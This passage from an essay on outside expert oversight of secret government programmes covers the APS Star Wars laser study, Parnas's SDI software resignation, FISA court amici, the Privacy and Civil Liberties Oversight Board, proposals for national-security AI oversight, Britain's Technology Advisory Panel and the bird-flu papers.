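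By June 1985 the SDI office had promised to cooperate, and the panel received classified information and extensive help from agencies, laboratories and contractors. The panel's job was to write an unclassified report that other scientists and the public could use. According to Physics Today, George Pake of Xerox, who chaired a separate review committee, wrote to the APS Council that the panel's access let readers trust that no secret information would overturn the basic conclusions. The cleared members of the National Research Council's cryptography committee gave the public much the same assurance nine years later.

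### Seven months of classification review

On September 25, 1986, the panel sent the SDI office a report of more than 800 typed pages. The panel believed the report contained nothing classified, but in December the office replied that roughly half was classified. The two sides went through the text paragraph by paragraph just before Christmas. Panel members then rewrote the disputed passages, often replacing an official figure with their own calculation or a reference to published research.

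An SDI official said in late January that the report would probably be out within a couple of weeks. Instead it went to lawyers and classification officers at the State Department, the Energy Department, the three armed services and the Defense Secretary's office. Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons* quotes a panel member asking, "After all, who wants to read an 800-page report?" On March 21 Patel received a censored version, which he and his colleagues considered unacceptable because the cuts damaged the report's integrity. After they negotiated, officials restored some of the material.

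The APS released the report on April 23, 1987, 210 days after the panel submitted it. Pake's committee thought the remaining cuts were small but significant. The cuts mainly removed detail about how an enemy could defeat the defences. Withholding it was reasonable on security grounds, but it weakened the public case against the programme more than the case for it.

### What the physicists found

The panel did not conclude that directed-energy weapons were impossible. It estimated that "even in the best of circumstances" scientists would need a decade or more of intensive research just to learn whether such weapons could work and survive an attack. In the American Physical Society's *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*, the panel wrote that every candidate needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality. Some were much further away:

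| Type of laser | Best result the panel reported | What a missile defence would need | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical (hydrogen or deuterium fluoride) | Just over 1 megawatt | 20 megawatts | 20-fold |
| Excimer, which fires ultraviolet pulses | 10 kilojoules per pulse | 100 megajoules per pulse | 10,000-fold |
| Free-electron, at a wavelength of about one micrometre | 1 megawatt at peak | 100,000 to 1,000,000 megawatts at peak | 100,000-fold or more |

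The first row gives corrected figures because the original summary put the chemical laser's shortfall at a factor of 100. The SDI office's review helped cause this mistake. According to Physics Today (1987), an early draft gave the laser's correct power, but the office changed it during the classification review. The office relented after *Aviation Week* printed the real figure. The panel then corrected the relevant chapter but forgot the summary, which still gave the power as above 200 kilowatts. The office maintained that it had commented only on classification and that the society was responsible for the content.

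Even with enough power, lasers on the ground would need clear skies, so a defence would need several sites far enough apart to have different weather. The panel calculated that with five sites, at least one would be usable 99.7% of the time. This fits a simple model in which clouds block each site 31% of the time, independently of the others, because 0.31⁵ is about 0.003. Lasers in orbit would avoid the weather but could be attacked. The panel also expected the Soviet Union to add decoys, harden its missiles and attack the satellites, perhaps for less money than the defence would cost.

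### The attacks on the study

Supporters of SDI responded at once. In *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation dated the day after the release, Holmes (1987) objected that the panel had ignored kinetic weapons, which destroy a missile by hitting it and which SDI planners hoped to deploy first. The objection was a fair warning against reading the study as a verdict on all missile defence. But directed-energy weapons had been central to the plan when the APS set the panel's task, and the SDI office changed its emphasis during the study.

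Frederick Seitz, a former APS president who chaired SDI's science advisory committee, told a meeting of House Republicans in May that the report was "not worthy of serious consideration". He said that its errors all made defence look harder than it was, and he compared the society's publishing standards with the decline of German physics journals under the Nazis. The SDI office was milder, praising the technical chapters but calling the conclusions "subjective and unduly pessimistic". It also said that some technologies had improved greatly since the panel wrote the report. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987) includes both responses.

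The most useful critic was Gregory Canavan, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, who rejected talk of a plot and criticised the calculations. He caught the mistake about chemical lasers, but his larger disagreement with the panel was about design. In *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987), he calculated that a free-electron laser in orbit would need an average power of only about 4 megawatts, while the panel's figure was 1,000. The co-chairs replied that their figure was for a single ground-based laser serving the whole defence, whose beam would have to travel much further and bounce off relay mirrors. They added that the SDI office's own designers had dropped the option of many small ground-based lasers.

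Both sides published their assumptions, so readers could judge this argument for themselves. That was an improvement on the Skipjack review. The debate also showed that even Canavan's more optimistic estimates depended on short ranges, quick aiming and satellites in low orbits, where they would be easier to attack.

The APS made its panel's position more difficult. The day after the study's release, the society's governing council declared that there should be "no early commitment to the deployment of SDI components", and printed this on the same page as a summary of the panel's findings. In an open letter, *The APS Council and the DEW study* (Avizonis, Bloembergen and colleagues, 1987), 14 of the 17 people who had produced the study objected to being linked to views on "matters neither we nor they studied". Val Fitch, the society's president, replied that the press had mostly overlooked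 the council's statement, but accepted that its timing might have helped people who wanted to discredit the report.

### Did the study change anything?

The New York Times put the study on its front page, and most large American newspapers covered it prominently, but *Time* and *Newsweek* did not cover it that week. Physics Today's *APS Star Wars study given prominent coverage in US press* said in June that it was too early to tell whether the study would have a lasting effect on public opinion.

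Congress was already losing patience with SDI when the study appeared. Months earlier, it had cut the administration's request for the 1987 fiscal year from $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion. The Scientist's *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast* predicted a similar cut for 1988, from $5.4 billion to $3.9 billion or less, and listed the study among several setbacks for the programme. The study probably made these cuts easier to defend, but it did not start them. The physicists' forecast proved more accurate than their critics'. The panel could not foresee a substantial role for directed-energy weapons in missile defence before 2000, and none was in service by then. Canavan and his colleague Lowell Wood had told Congress that an effective defence was a reasonable prospect within ten years.

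### David Parnas resigns

The APS panel left out one of the hardest parts of missile defence, the software that would run it. The SDI office had convened its own panel on the software in 1985 and paid its nine members $1,000 a day each. One member was David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada. He was a US citizen with a security clearance who had advised the military for years and worked on software for its aircraft, so officials could not easily dismiss him as an opponent of defence research.

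Parnas resigned on June 28, 1985, within about two months of being asked to serve. With his letter he sent eight short essays explaining why nobody could ever trust the software. The New York Times reported his resignation by mid-July in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985), and two journals later printed the essays in full.

Parnas (1985) begins his argument in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* with a difference between software and most other engineering. A bridge or a simple electrical circuit usually behaves continuously, so a small change in load produces a small change in response. Engineers can test a few cases and calculate the rest. Software moves between a vast number of separate states, and one wrong bit can change the result completely. Nobody can test every state, and success in one case is little evidence of success in the next.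 Programmers make software reliable by using it, finding the faults and fixing them.

A missile defence would rule out this process. Its programmers would have to rely on assumptions about Soviet missiles and decoys, which the Soviet Union could change on the day of the attack. They could not test the whole system under realistic conditions without something close to a nuclear war. Parts of the network would be failing under fire in unpredictable combinations, and the battle would be over before anyone could correct a fault. Parnas concluded that even if the system happened to work, nobody could ever have the confidence in it that Reagan's goal required.

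Parnas did not think mathematical proofs of correctness would solve the problem. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but here the right specification depended partly on an enemy's secret choices.

### The reply from the remaining members

Other panel members told reporters that Parnas had been too hasty. They saw their job as exploring the problems and trying to solve them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*. They met for 17 days that summer and reported in December that industry could develop adequate computers and software "within the next several years".

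But the panel agreed with much of what Parnas had written. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), the panel's report, accepted that software faced "inflexible limits" in complexity and reliability, and considered battle management the most important problem in the programme. The panel proposed changing the system to suit the software. Earlier plans had assumed tight central coordination, with programmers writing the control software after others had designed the weapons. The panel preferred loosely connected groups of weapons and sensors that could fight mostly on their own. Engineers could then test a small part and estimate from it how the full system would perform.

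This was a serious answer to the problem of size but a weaker one to that of testing. If a thousand satellites run the same program, a Soviet trick that fools one may fool them all, and testing a small group would not reveal a trick nobody had thought of.

The two sides also had different standards for success. Parnas judged the software against Reagan's promise to make nuclear weapons obsolete. The panel did not expect early deployments to be nearly perfect, and thought a defence would be worthwhile if it left Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed. A system that stopped half the warheads might meet the panel's standard but not Parnas's. Both could have been right about the software, but the public still needed to know which standard the government was promising to meet.

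### Was resigning an effective protest?

In an interview titled *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (Parnas, 1987), Parnas said he had felt the public was being misled and did not want to take part. Because he was the first scientist hired by the SDI office known to have quit, his views made news in the United States, Canada and Europe. Few people would have read his essays if they had appeared as an appendix to a government report.

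Parnas's departure did not stop the programme. The SDI office kept the panel, which finished its work without its strongest critic, and then quoted the panel's optimistic conclusion at the top of its own memorandum. If he had stayed, he might have pushed for a written dissent, but the office would not have had to publish it. He may have influenced the panel's emphasis on simpler, testable designs. Its members thanked him in the report, along with several other experts, but did not say what he had contributed.

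Parnas's protest worked as well as it did because he could make his case without classified information. Everything the panel discussed as a group was unclassified, so he could publish within weeks, while the APS physicists waited seven months. A reviewer who quit over a flaw in a classified AI system could tell the public little more than that something was wrong. Parnas also had a university post to return to. A resignation can draw attention only once, and the critic then loses access.

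### Does it matter who picks the panel?

The SDI office chose the more optimistic panel and the APS chose the more sceptical one, which suggests that it matters who selects a panel. But the APS panel was hardly a group of outsiders. Several members came from weapons laboratories, and most worked or consulted for organisations that SDI funded, according to a summary of a talk by the historian Benjamin Wilson (Consortium for History of Science, Technology and Medicine, 2018). One member, Petras Avizonis of the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, told a newspaper that the study had found no law of physics that ruled the weapons out. Wood, however, complained that some members had privately opposed SDI.

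Historians still argue about how independent such physicists could be. In January 2026 Wilson published a critical article about Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, physicists who advised the government on weapons and opposed SDI. In *Responsibility in scholarship*, the historian Barton Bernstein (2026) called the article "demeaning" and challenged its evidence and its focus on the military-industrial complex. As with the cryptographers, a rule that excluded everyone with such ties would leave few competent reviewers.

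The question a panel must answer may matter more than its membership. The SDI office appointed its computing panel "to devise an appropriate computational/communication response" to the battle-management problem, and so assumed that a solution existed. Parnas left because he wanted to answer a different question, whether anyone could build a trustworthy system. The APS wrote the charter for its own panel and asked about the state of the science. JASON's members choose one another, but they still answer the questions that sponsors bring them.

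The study's funding also mattered, because the SDI office was not paying Patel and his colleagues and could not end the study. When officials sent back the censored report in March 1987, the group could therefore refuse it and keep negotiating. The office could still have withheld permission to publish the classified material, but a Nobel laureate and a scientific society would have been free to complain in public.

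## Cleared critics in intelligence oversight: the surveillance court and the privacy board

JASON's members wait for an agency to bring them a question, but in intelligence oversight, Congress has given some critics a role that the agencies cannot simply decline. Private lawyers can argue against the government in a secret surveillance court, and a small federal board can read classified files and publish its opinion of the programmes they describe. The board's members are federal officials, so they are outsiders only in a loose sense, but they have come from universities and law firms and do not work for the agencies they examine.

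### A court that hears one side

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978, after investigators found that intelligence agencies had spied on American activists and politicians. The Chief Justice chooses its 11 judges from the federal district courts. In a typical case, the government asks to monitor a suspected spy, and a judge decides whether there is probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The target is not told, because a warning would make the surveillance easy to avoid, and no one argues on the target's behalf. Police get ordinary wiretap orders in the same one-sided way, but a defendant can usually challenge the wiretap before trial. Most targets of intelligence surveillance never get that chance, because they are not put on trial and never learn that they were monitored.

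The court's work later grew from deciding whether an individual target was a spy to reviewing whole programmes. Section 702, which Congress added to the surveillance law in 2008, let agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate order for each person. Officials sent the court a certification, usually every year, with their procedures for choosing targets, handling Americans' messages and searching the results, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The judge had to decide whether those procedures satisfied the statute and the Constitution.

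The best-known failure of one-sided hearings concerned a different law, Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records "relevant" to an investigation. In 2006 the court accepted that this allowed the NSA to collect records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk, showing who called whom, when and for how long. Judges renewed the programme for seven years without writing an opinion explaining why it was legal. The court issued its first such opinion in August 2013, two months after the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden made the programme public.

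### What an amicus may see and do

Congress responded with the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, which let the court hear from amici curiae, people who advise a court on a case without being parties to it. The presiding judges of the surveillance court and its appeals court, the Court of Review, keep a list of at least five eligible people. The judges can choose experts in privacy, intelligence collection or communications technology.

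A judge must appoint an amicus when a case "presents a novel or significant interpretation of the law", unless the judge finds that an appointment is not appropriate. The judge also decides whether a case meets that description. Judges may appoint an amicus in any other case too, for example to explain a technology.

This trigger depends on legal questions, so it does little to catch false statements of fact. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to the Trump campaign. The applications raised no obvious new legal question, and no amicus had taken part. An amicus who saw only the applications might have missed the omissions anyway.

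An amicus must be eligible for a security clearance. When the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review appointed the lawyer Marc Zwillinger in February 2016, it relied on the Justice Department's security staff to confirm his eligibility, according to its *FISCR Order Appointing Amicus Curiae and Briefing Order* (2016). The Justice Department also argues the government's side in these cases, so it could use the check to keep out a difficult opponent, though there is no public sign that it has.

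Once an amicus is cleared, the court decides which documents are relevant to the task, and the law allows access to classified material only as far as national security permits. The U.S. government's *Notice Concerning the Court's Order of December 14, 2020, Appointing Amicus Curiae* (2020) concerns the appointment of Amy Jeffress, a former federal prosecutor. The court attached two lists of documents that it had found relevant and safe to share. The government had to hand them over within four days, or after her clearances were confirmed. An amicus appointed this way gets documents quickly but has to rely on the judge to decide which ones matter.

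Amici cannot appeal, although the government can take a denied application to the Court of Review. When the court rejects an amicus's argument, the case goes to the Court of Review only if the judge decides that the question needs a uniform answer or that review would serve the interests of justice. The Court of Review can similarly pass a question to the Supreme Court. In May 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 for an amendment by Mike Lee and Patrick Leahy that would have required amici in more kinds of case, widened their access and let them ask for an appeal. The bill containing it never became law.

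### When the judges listened

Zwillinger's case reached the Court of Review this way. The government wanted to record digits that people dial after a call connects, such as a bank account or prescription number, under an order that covers dialling information but not the content of a call. Zwillinger argued that the law did not allow this. In April 2016 the court sided with the government. It held that investigators could collect all the digits if no reasonably available technology could separate dialling information from content, as long as they did not use the content in their investigations.

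Jeffress had lost a more important argument a few months earlier. FBI agents could search messages collected under Section 702 for an American's name, even in an ordinary criminal case. She told Judge Thomas Hogan that this went far beyond the purpose of the collection. Hogan disagreed and approved the procedures in November 2015. But he ordered the FBI to report each time its staff reviewed an American's information after a search not meant to find foreign intelligence, so her objection produced a new record.

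Amici did better on the same subject in 2018. That January, Congress had required agencies to keep a record of every search term that referred to an American. The FBI proposed to log all its search terms without marking which ones were about Americans. Amici argued that this broke the new law, and in October Judge James Boasberg agreed. He also found the FBI's safeguards inadequate because it had run so many improper searches, and he endorsed the amici's suggestion that agents write down their reason for a search before reading the results. The government appealed, and the Court of Review upheld the ruling on record-keeping in July 2019. The FBI then rewrote its procedures to include both changes.

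This is good evidence that amici can change a result, but Congress had given these amici a clear rule to cite, which Jeffress had lacked in 2015, and the government's own reports had revealed the improper searches.

Such appointments are uncommon compared with the court's workload. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Activities of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts for 2024* reports 352 applications that year. The office must also report the number and names of the amici appointed, and how many times a judge found an appointment inappropriate. Its first report, covering the last seven months of 2015, lists four appointments and five such findings. In three of those five matters, the judges appointed somebody anyway under their general power. The number of appointments is a poor measure of influence, however, because one ruling on Section 702 can affect far more people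 than hundreds of individual wiretaps.

### The 2024 changes and the lapse of Section 702

In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for two years and required the court to appoint an amicus whenever it reviewed a yearly certification, unless a judge found this inappropriate or likely to cause undue delay. The same law limited amici to the issues the judge identifies. This is a serious restriction because an amicus's job is to find what the judge has missed, and one who notices a separate problem in the file may have no formal way to raise it.

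Under the new requirement, amici now comment on every yearly certification, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog that summarised a government study of the programme. The blog credits them with tighter limits on what agencies may disclose about Americans when using Section 702 data to vet foreign travellers. It also reports that some members of Congress can now observe the court's proceedings but still disagree with the Justice Department about the conditions.

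The public learns what an amicus argued only if officials release the opinion. The U.S. Code's *Declassification of significant decisions, orders, and opinions* requires the Director of National Intelligence to review important rulings and publish as much as practicable. The review may take up to 180 days, counted from the day it begins. The court reportedly approved a new Section 702 certification in March 2026. The leaders of the Senate intelligence committee, one from each party, asked officials to publish the order within 15 days, but no such order appeared to be public by June 22, according to the Congressional Research Service.

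By then Congress had let Section 702 expire, on June 12. Existing orders stay in force until they run out, so surveillance under the March approval could continue for up to a year. If Congress does not revive the programme, amici will have no more yearly certifications to review. The government would generally need an order for each target, and those cases seldom raise legal questions that require an amicus.

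### A board that can read everything and order nothing

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board helped create the amici. In January 2014 it recommended that the court hear from a panel of independent lawyers, and Congress adopted a weaker version the following year.

The board grew out of a recommendation by the 9/11 Commission. Congress set it up inside the White House in 2004 and made it an independent agency in 2007. The president fills its five seats with the Senate's consent, and no more than three members may belong to the same party. Members serve six-year terms and can stay for up to a year afterwards. Only the chair works full time.

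The privacy board's members and staff hold clearances and have a legal right to the relevant records of any executive agency, including classified ones. They can also interview officials. To get documents from a private company, they must ask the Attorney General to issue a subpoena. The board oversees government action against terrorism, so it has no general authority over spying on foreign governments or over military operations.

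The privacy board must publish as much of its reports as it can without revealing secrets. It cannot order an agency to do anything, but it can embarrass one, because it must tell Congress when officials go ahead with a proposal it advised against.

### Two reports from 2014

After Snowden's disclosures, the board published its two most influential reports within six months of each other but reached very different conclusions in them. For both reports, members drew on classified briefings and documents and on public hearings, where they also heard from critics of the programmes.

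The first, in January 2014, concerned the bulk collection of telephone records. Three of the five members found that Section 215 did not authorise it. They reasoned that the records had no connection to a specific investigation when the NSA collected them, and that "relevant" could not cover nearly everything. The statute also allowed the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain records, and did not provide for telephone companies to hand over new records every day. The other two members disagreed with this reading of the law.

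The board also checked whether the programme worked. Intelligence officials had said it helped to stop terrorist plots, and the board used classified details to review a dozen of their examples. It found no threat to the United States in which the telephone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome. An outsider without a clearance could have made the board's legal argument but could not have reviewed this classified evidence.

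In July the board reported on Section 702 and found that its core was lawful and valuable. The programme was large, with about 89,000 foreign targets in 2013, but analysts had to choose each target individually instead of collecting everything. The members were more worried about other aspects of the programme, including the amount of Americans' communications it collected, searches for Americans by name, and the collection of messages that merely mentioned a target. They recommended tighter rules, and some wanted a court to approve searches for Americans but could not get a majority.

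The report on telephone records had the clearer effect on the law. The USA FREEDOM Act ended bulk collection in 2015, though the board was not the only cause. A separate group of presidential advisers had recommended a similar change in December 2013, President Obama announced his own plans six days before the report came out, and a federal appeals court ruled against the programme shortly before Congress acted. But the finding about the dozen cases made the programme much harder to defend as essential.

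The Section 702 report changed what the public knew more than it changed the statute. At the board's request, officials declassified over 100 facts about the programme, so later critics could argue from an accurate description. Congress renewed Section 702 in 2018 without requiring a warrant for most searches. In 2017, the NSA stopped collecting messages that only mentioned a target. It did so after reporting violations to the surveillance court, which probably influenced the decision more than the board's earlier doubts.

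### The removals of January 2025

In January 2025 the White House asked the board's three Democratic members to resign, and President Trump dismissed them when they did not. They were Sharon Bradford Franklin, the chair; Travis LeBlanc, a lawyer; and Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist. Only Beth Williams, a Republican who had served in the Justice Department during Trump's first term, remained. The board needs three members for a quorum, so it could no longer vote to open an investigation or issue a report of its own.

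LeBlanc and Felten sued. Franklin did not join them, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025), which also notes that LeBlanc could have stayed until 2028. Their case was difficult because the statute does not expressly restrict the president's power to dismiss members. Congress had stated in 2004 that members served at the president's pleasure, but dropped those words when it made the board independent.

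Judge Reggie Walton ruled for them in May 2025. In his *Memorandum Opinion* he described the board as "an independent, nonpartisan board of experts" and found that dismissing members without cause was incompatible with that design. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, put his order on hold in July, so neither man could return to work while the government appealed. Members of Congress (2025) filed a brief supporting the dismissed members. Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reported that the appeals court then delayed the case until the Supreme Court decided a related one about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

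In that decision, *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three on June 29, 2026, that Congress could not protect the FTC's commissioners from dismissal, because they exercise executive power and must answer to the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court did not fully define executive power but gave examples, such as making rules for private parties, deciding cases against them and suing in the government's name.

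The privacy board does none of these things. This is now probably the dismissed members' best constitutional argument, though the board's lawyers could once have called it a weakness. A court could accept the argument and still rule against the members by finding that Congress never restricted dismissals. The case was still undecided in mid-November 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) argued for the two men. *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reports that four days after that article, the appeals court considered the dismissal of members of two obscure boards, very likely including this one.

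### What one member can still publish

The board had lacked a quorum before, from early 2017 until October 2018, and in October 2024 its members adopted a policy for operating without one. In a talk after the removals, Williams said that staff could continue the projects the full board had opened and publish the results with her approval. One of these projects was a review of privacy safeguards that the United States had promised to Europeans. The policy did not allow the board itself to reach conclusions. A study of facial recognition at airports had been under way for several years, but the board could not issue its report without a quorum, according to an interview in Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers*.

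The arrangement got its hardest test in April 2026, when the staff published a study that largely praised the Section 702 programme shortly before it was due to expire. The study, PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), lists Williams as the board's only member. Staff concluded that recent reforms had improved compliance, but warned that FBI agents might now be searching for Americans too rarely and could miss threats. Official figures released the same day show that the FBI ran 7,413 such searches in 2025, up from 5,518 in 2024 but far below the more than 57,000 in 2023.

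Civil liberties groups dismissed the study. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "a BethCLOB report", as Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reported. A spokesperson replied that the staff had followed the rules the full board adopted in 2024.

The study may well be accurate, and its critics had not shown otherwise. The Volokh Conspiracy found it detailed and thought it might be useful to members of Congress who were unsure about renewing the programme. But readers without clearances can't check a classified review and have to judge it partly by who signed it. In 2014 they could read why two members disagreed with the legal finding on telephone records, and could see that the members who criticised one programme had defended most of another. A study approved by one person gives readers neither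 kind of evidence.

### Independence that rests on appointment

Six-year terms, Senate confirmation and a limit on members from one party did not protect the privacy board from a president who was willing to dismiss its members. These rules affect how people join the board, and none explicitly prevents a president from removing members.

The quorum rule made things worse, because it lets a president stop all of the board's formal work by dismissing three people. The Congressional Research Service lists quorum requirements among the ways Congress could still restrain agencies that a president controls, since an agency with too few members cannot act. That makes sense for an agency that issues orders to the public, but a watchdog's main risk is being unable to act.

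The president's side has a respectable argument, because voters elect the president and not the board, and an adviser who can never be dismissed may become lazy or partisan. But this board could only describe and criticise policies, not block them, so a president who disagreed was always free to ignore it and explain why.

Congress could reduce the damage without settling the constitutional question. It could let the remaining members or the senior staff finish and publish any study already under way. It could also state that members may be dismissed only for misconduct, and leave the courts to decide whether *Slaughter* allows this for a body that only gives advice. Moving the appointments to Congress would prevent the president from dismissing members, but a board outside the executive branch would have to negotiate for the classified files that the current board can demand.

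Amici are somewhat better protected because judges select them. A president cannot fire an amicus, but could try to withdraw the person's clearance, as Trump did with Mark Zaid. The court could still appoint someone else from its list.

### A similar board for national-security AI

In April 2024, nine months before the removals, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, and Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) proposed using the privacy board as a model for overseeing AI. Their article, *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, appeared in Just Security. The White House had just told civilian agencies to disclose their uses of AI, assess the risks and let people challenge decisions made with it, but had exempted national security systems.

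Patel and Toomey argued that other checks would not fill this gap, because people rarely learn that a secret system has affected them, and those who sue face government claims of secrecy. In the version of their article published by the Brennan Center, they wrote that systems whose data and rules the public can't examine would make this worse. Their concern is close to Deeks's double black box, but Deeks looks mainly to existing institutions and companies, while Patel and Toomey wanted a permanent body with access to the secrets and a duty to inform the public.

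A board of this kind would first need to know which systems exist. Just Security's *Bringing Transparency to National Security Uses of Artificial Intelligence* called for every agency to keep an inventory of its national security AI, recording each system's purpose, training data and risks. Agencies would also publish yearly reports with error rates, and would review their legal memos and test results for release. As an example of why existing paperwork is not enough, the article notes that the FBI uses AI to score tips from the public, but its published privacy assessment of that system does not mention AI.

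The privacy board had already begun to work on AI. In July 2024 it held a public forum on the use of AI in counterterrorism, and *Comment of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center* (2024) responded to it. But the board's remit is limited to terrorism. It could examine software that puts travellers on a watchlist, but not necessarily the NSA's tests of frontier models or a system that selects military targets.

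Staffing is the most obvious practical objection. The privacy board has never had more than a few dozen employees, most of its members work part time, and it has spent long periods with too few members to act. A new board would have to cover many more agencies and systems. It would also compete with AI companies for the same specialists, while offering government pay and the usual wait for clearances. Congress could pay more and start clearing candidates early, but it has not done this for the privacy board.

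Technical skill is a harder problem. The 2014 reports depended mostly on reading documents, questioning officials and interpreting statutes, which lawyers do well. Lawyers could use the same methods to learn whether an agency had permission to use an AI system and what its rules were, but not how often the system was wrong or whether it failed more often for some groups of people. To learn that, staff would have to test the system themselves on realistic data, inside the agency's secure network. Felten could have directed such work, but he was the only computer scientist among the five members.

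The board took about seven months to report on telephone records and several years on facial recognition, which would be too slow for many AI models. A new board could deal with this by checking how agencies test and approve their systems and examining only a few models in depth. It would miss some faults, but its findings would stay useful after the models changed.

None of this resolves the objection that arose after Patel and Toomey wrote. A president could empty a new board just as easily if it had the same appointment rules, and might have more reason to do so if it criticised military AI.

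### Britain's Technology Advisory Panel

Britain keeps its technical advisers separate from the people who make legal decisions. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, ministers issue warrants for the most intrusive surveillance. A judicial commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, must normally approve each one before it takes effect. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner leads these judges and a team of inspectors. The Act also requires the Commissioner to maintain a Technology Advisory Panel.

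The panel advises on how changing technology affects surveillance and how agencies can use their powers with less intrusion on privacy. It can also advise ministers if they ask. Its advice cannot constrain a commissioner's decision, according to *Technology Advisory Panel*, a page from the Commissioner's office (IPCO). The panel's first chair was Sir Bernard Silverman, a statistician and former chief scientific adviser to the Home Office. The current chair is Dame Muffy Calder, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow.

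Members have the same legal right as the judges to demand documents and information from the agencies. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*, they attended inspections in person that year and briefed the Commissioner's staff on subjects including encryption, drones and machine learning. They also gave "crucial support" to an investigation of a serious compliance failure with significant national security implications. This is the Commissioner's own assessment and the details are secret, but an oversight office had little reason to invent it.

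The Commissioner appoints the panel's members, so the agencies and the ministers who direct them do not control who sits on it. In January 2026, IPCO (2026) announced that the Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, had reappointed Calder for two more years. A chair who wanted another term would have to please the Commissioner, not the organisations under inspection. This protection is incomplete because the prime minister appoints the Commissioner, though only on the joint recommendation of senior judges and the Lord Chancellor.

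The panel has much less freedom to address the public than the American board had. The Commissioner decides whether to release its advice, and according to IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel* publications page, much of it is too sensitive to publish. The published papers are mostly explanations, including a short 2021 guide to cloud computing and a 2022 paper on the factors that affect how far surveillance intrudes on privacy. The panel also reports every year, but its chapter in IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2024* is only about three pages long.

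The British arrangement has an advantage for judging a secret AI system. A judicial commissioner who learns from the panel that a tool is unreliable can refuse to approve a warrant that depends on it, whereas the American board could only hope that Congress or an agency would act on its report. But the American board could tell the public that a programme had not made a concrete difference in a single case. Calder's panel would need the Commissioner's agreement to make the same conclusion about a British programme public.

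## Biosecurity review: the bird-flu papers and secret biodefence research

Anyone who wants to publish something about a surveillance programme has to justify it, because the programmes begin in secret, whereas most research on dangerous germs begins in the open and the people who want secrecy have to make the case. Since 2004 the US government has had a board of outside experts, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, to advise it on such cases. The government also runs biodefence research that is secret from the start, and has mostly left its own officials to review it.

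### A board that can only advise

The idea for the board came from a National Academies committee led by Gerald Fink of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The committee met between April 2002 and January 2003 to look for ways to reduce the threat of bioterrorism without hindering biological research. Its 2004 report, usually called the Fink report, recommended a national board to guide the review of "dual-use" research, legitimate work that someone could misuse to cause harm. The health secretary chartered the board in March 2004, according to Shea's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* (2007).

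The health secretary appoints up to 25 voting members to the board, who have included biologists, doctors, lawyers and security specialists. Under the original charter, none of them could be a federal employee, but officials from about 15 departments and agencies attended as non-voting members. The board began with voluntary guidelines and no penalties, as The Scientist's *New US board for biosecurity* reported. It can recommend that a journal omit part of a paper, but neither the journal nor the government has to follow the recommendation.

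The charter on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) web page *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* does not require board members to hold security clearances, but it lists intelligence and military biodefence among the kinds of expertise the secretary may want. An employee of NIH, the government's main funder of medical research, calls the board's meetings and approves every agenda.

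In 2005, the health secretary asked the board about a particular paper for the first time. Scientists had reconstructed the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, and *Science* was about to publish their work. All the members agreed that the benefits of publishing outweighed the risk of misuse. They asked only for an accompanying editorial on security, which *Science* printed.

### The two bird-flu papers

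The board's hardest case began in 2011. The H5N1 bird-flu virus rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced a form of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. NIH had helped fund both teams. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

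In December 2011 the board advised both journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The editors agreed to wait while the government looked for a way to give those details to the scientists and health officials who needed them. This would have been a form of structured access, but officials found no workable way to provide it. In January, leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments.

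At a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in mid-February 2012, a group made up mostly of flu specialists concluded that publishing the full papers after a delay would do more for public health than publishing partial versions quickly. Fouchier and Kawaoka meanwhile revised their manuscripts.

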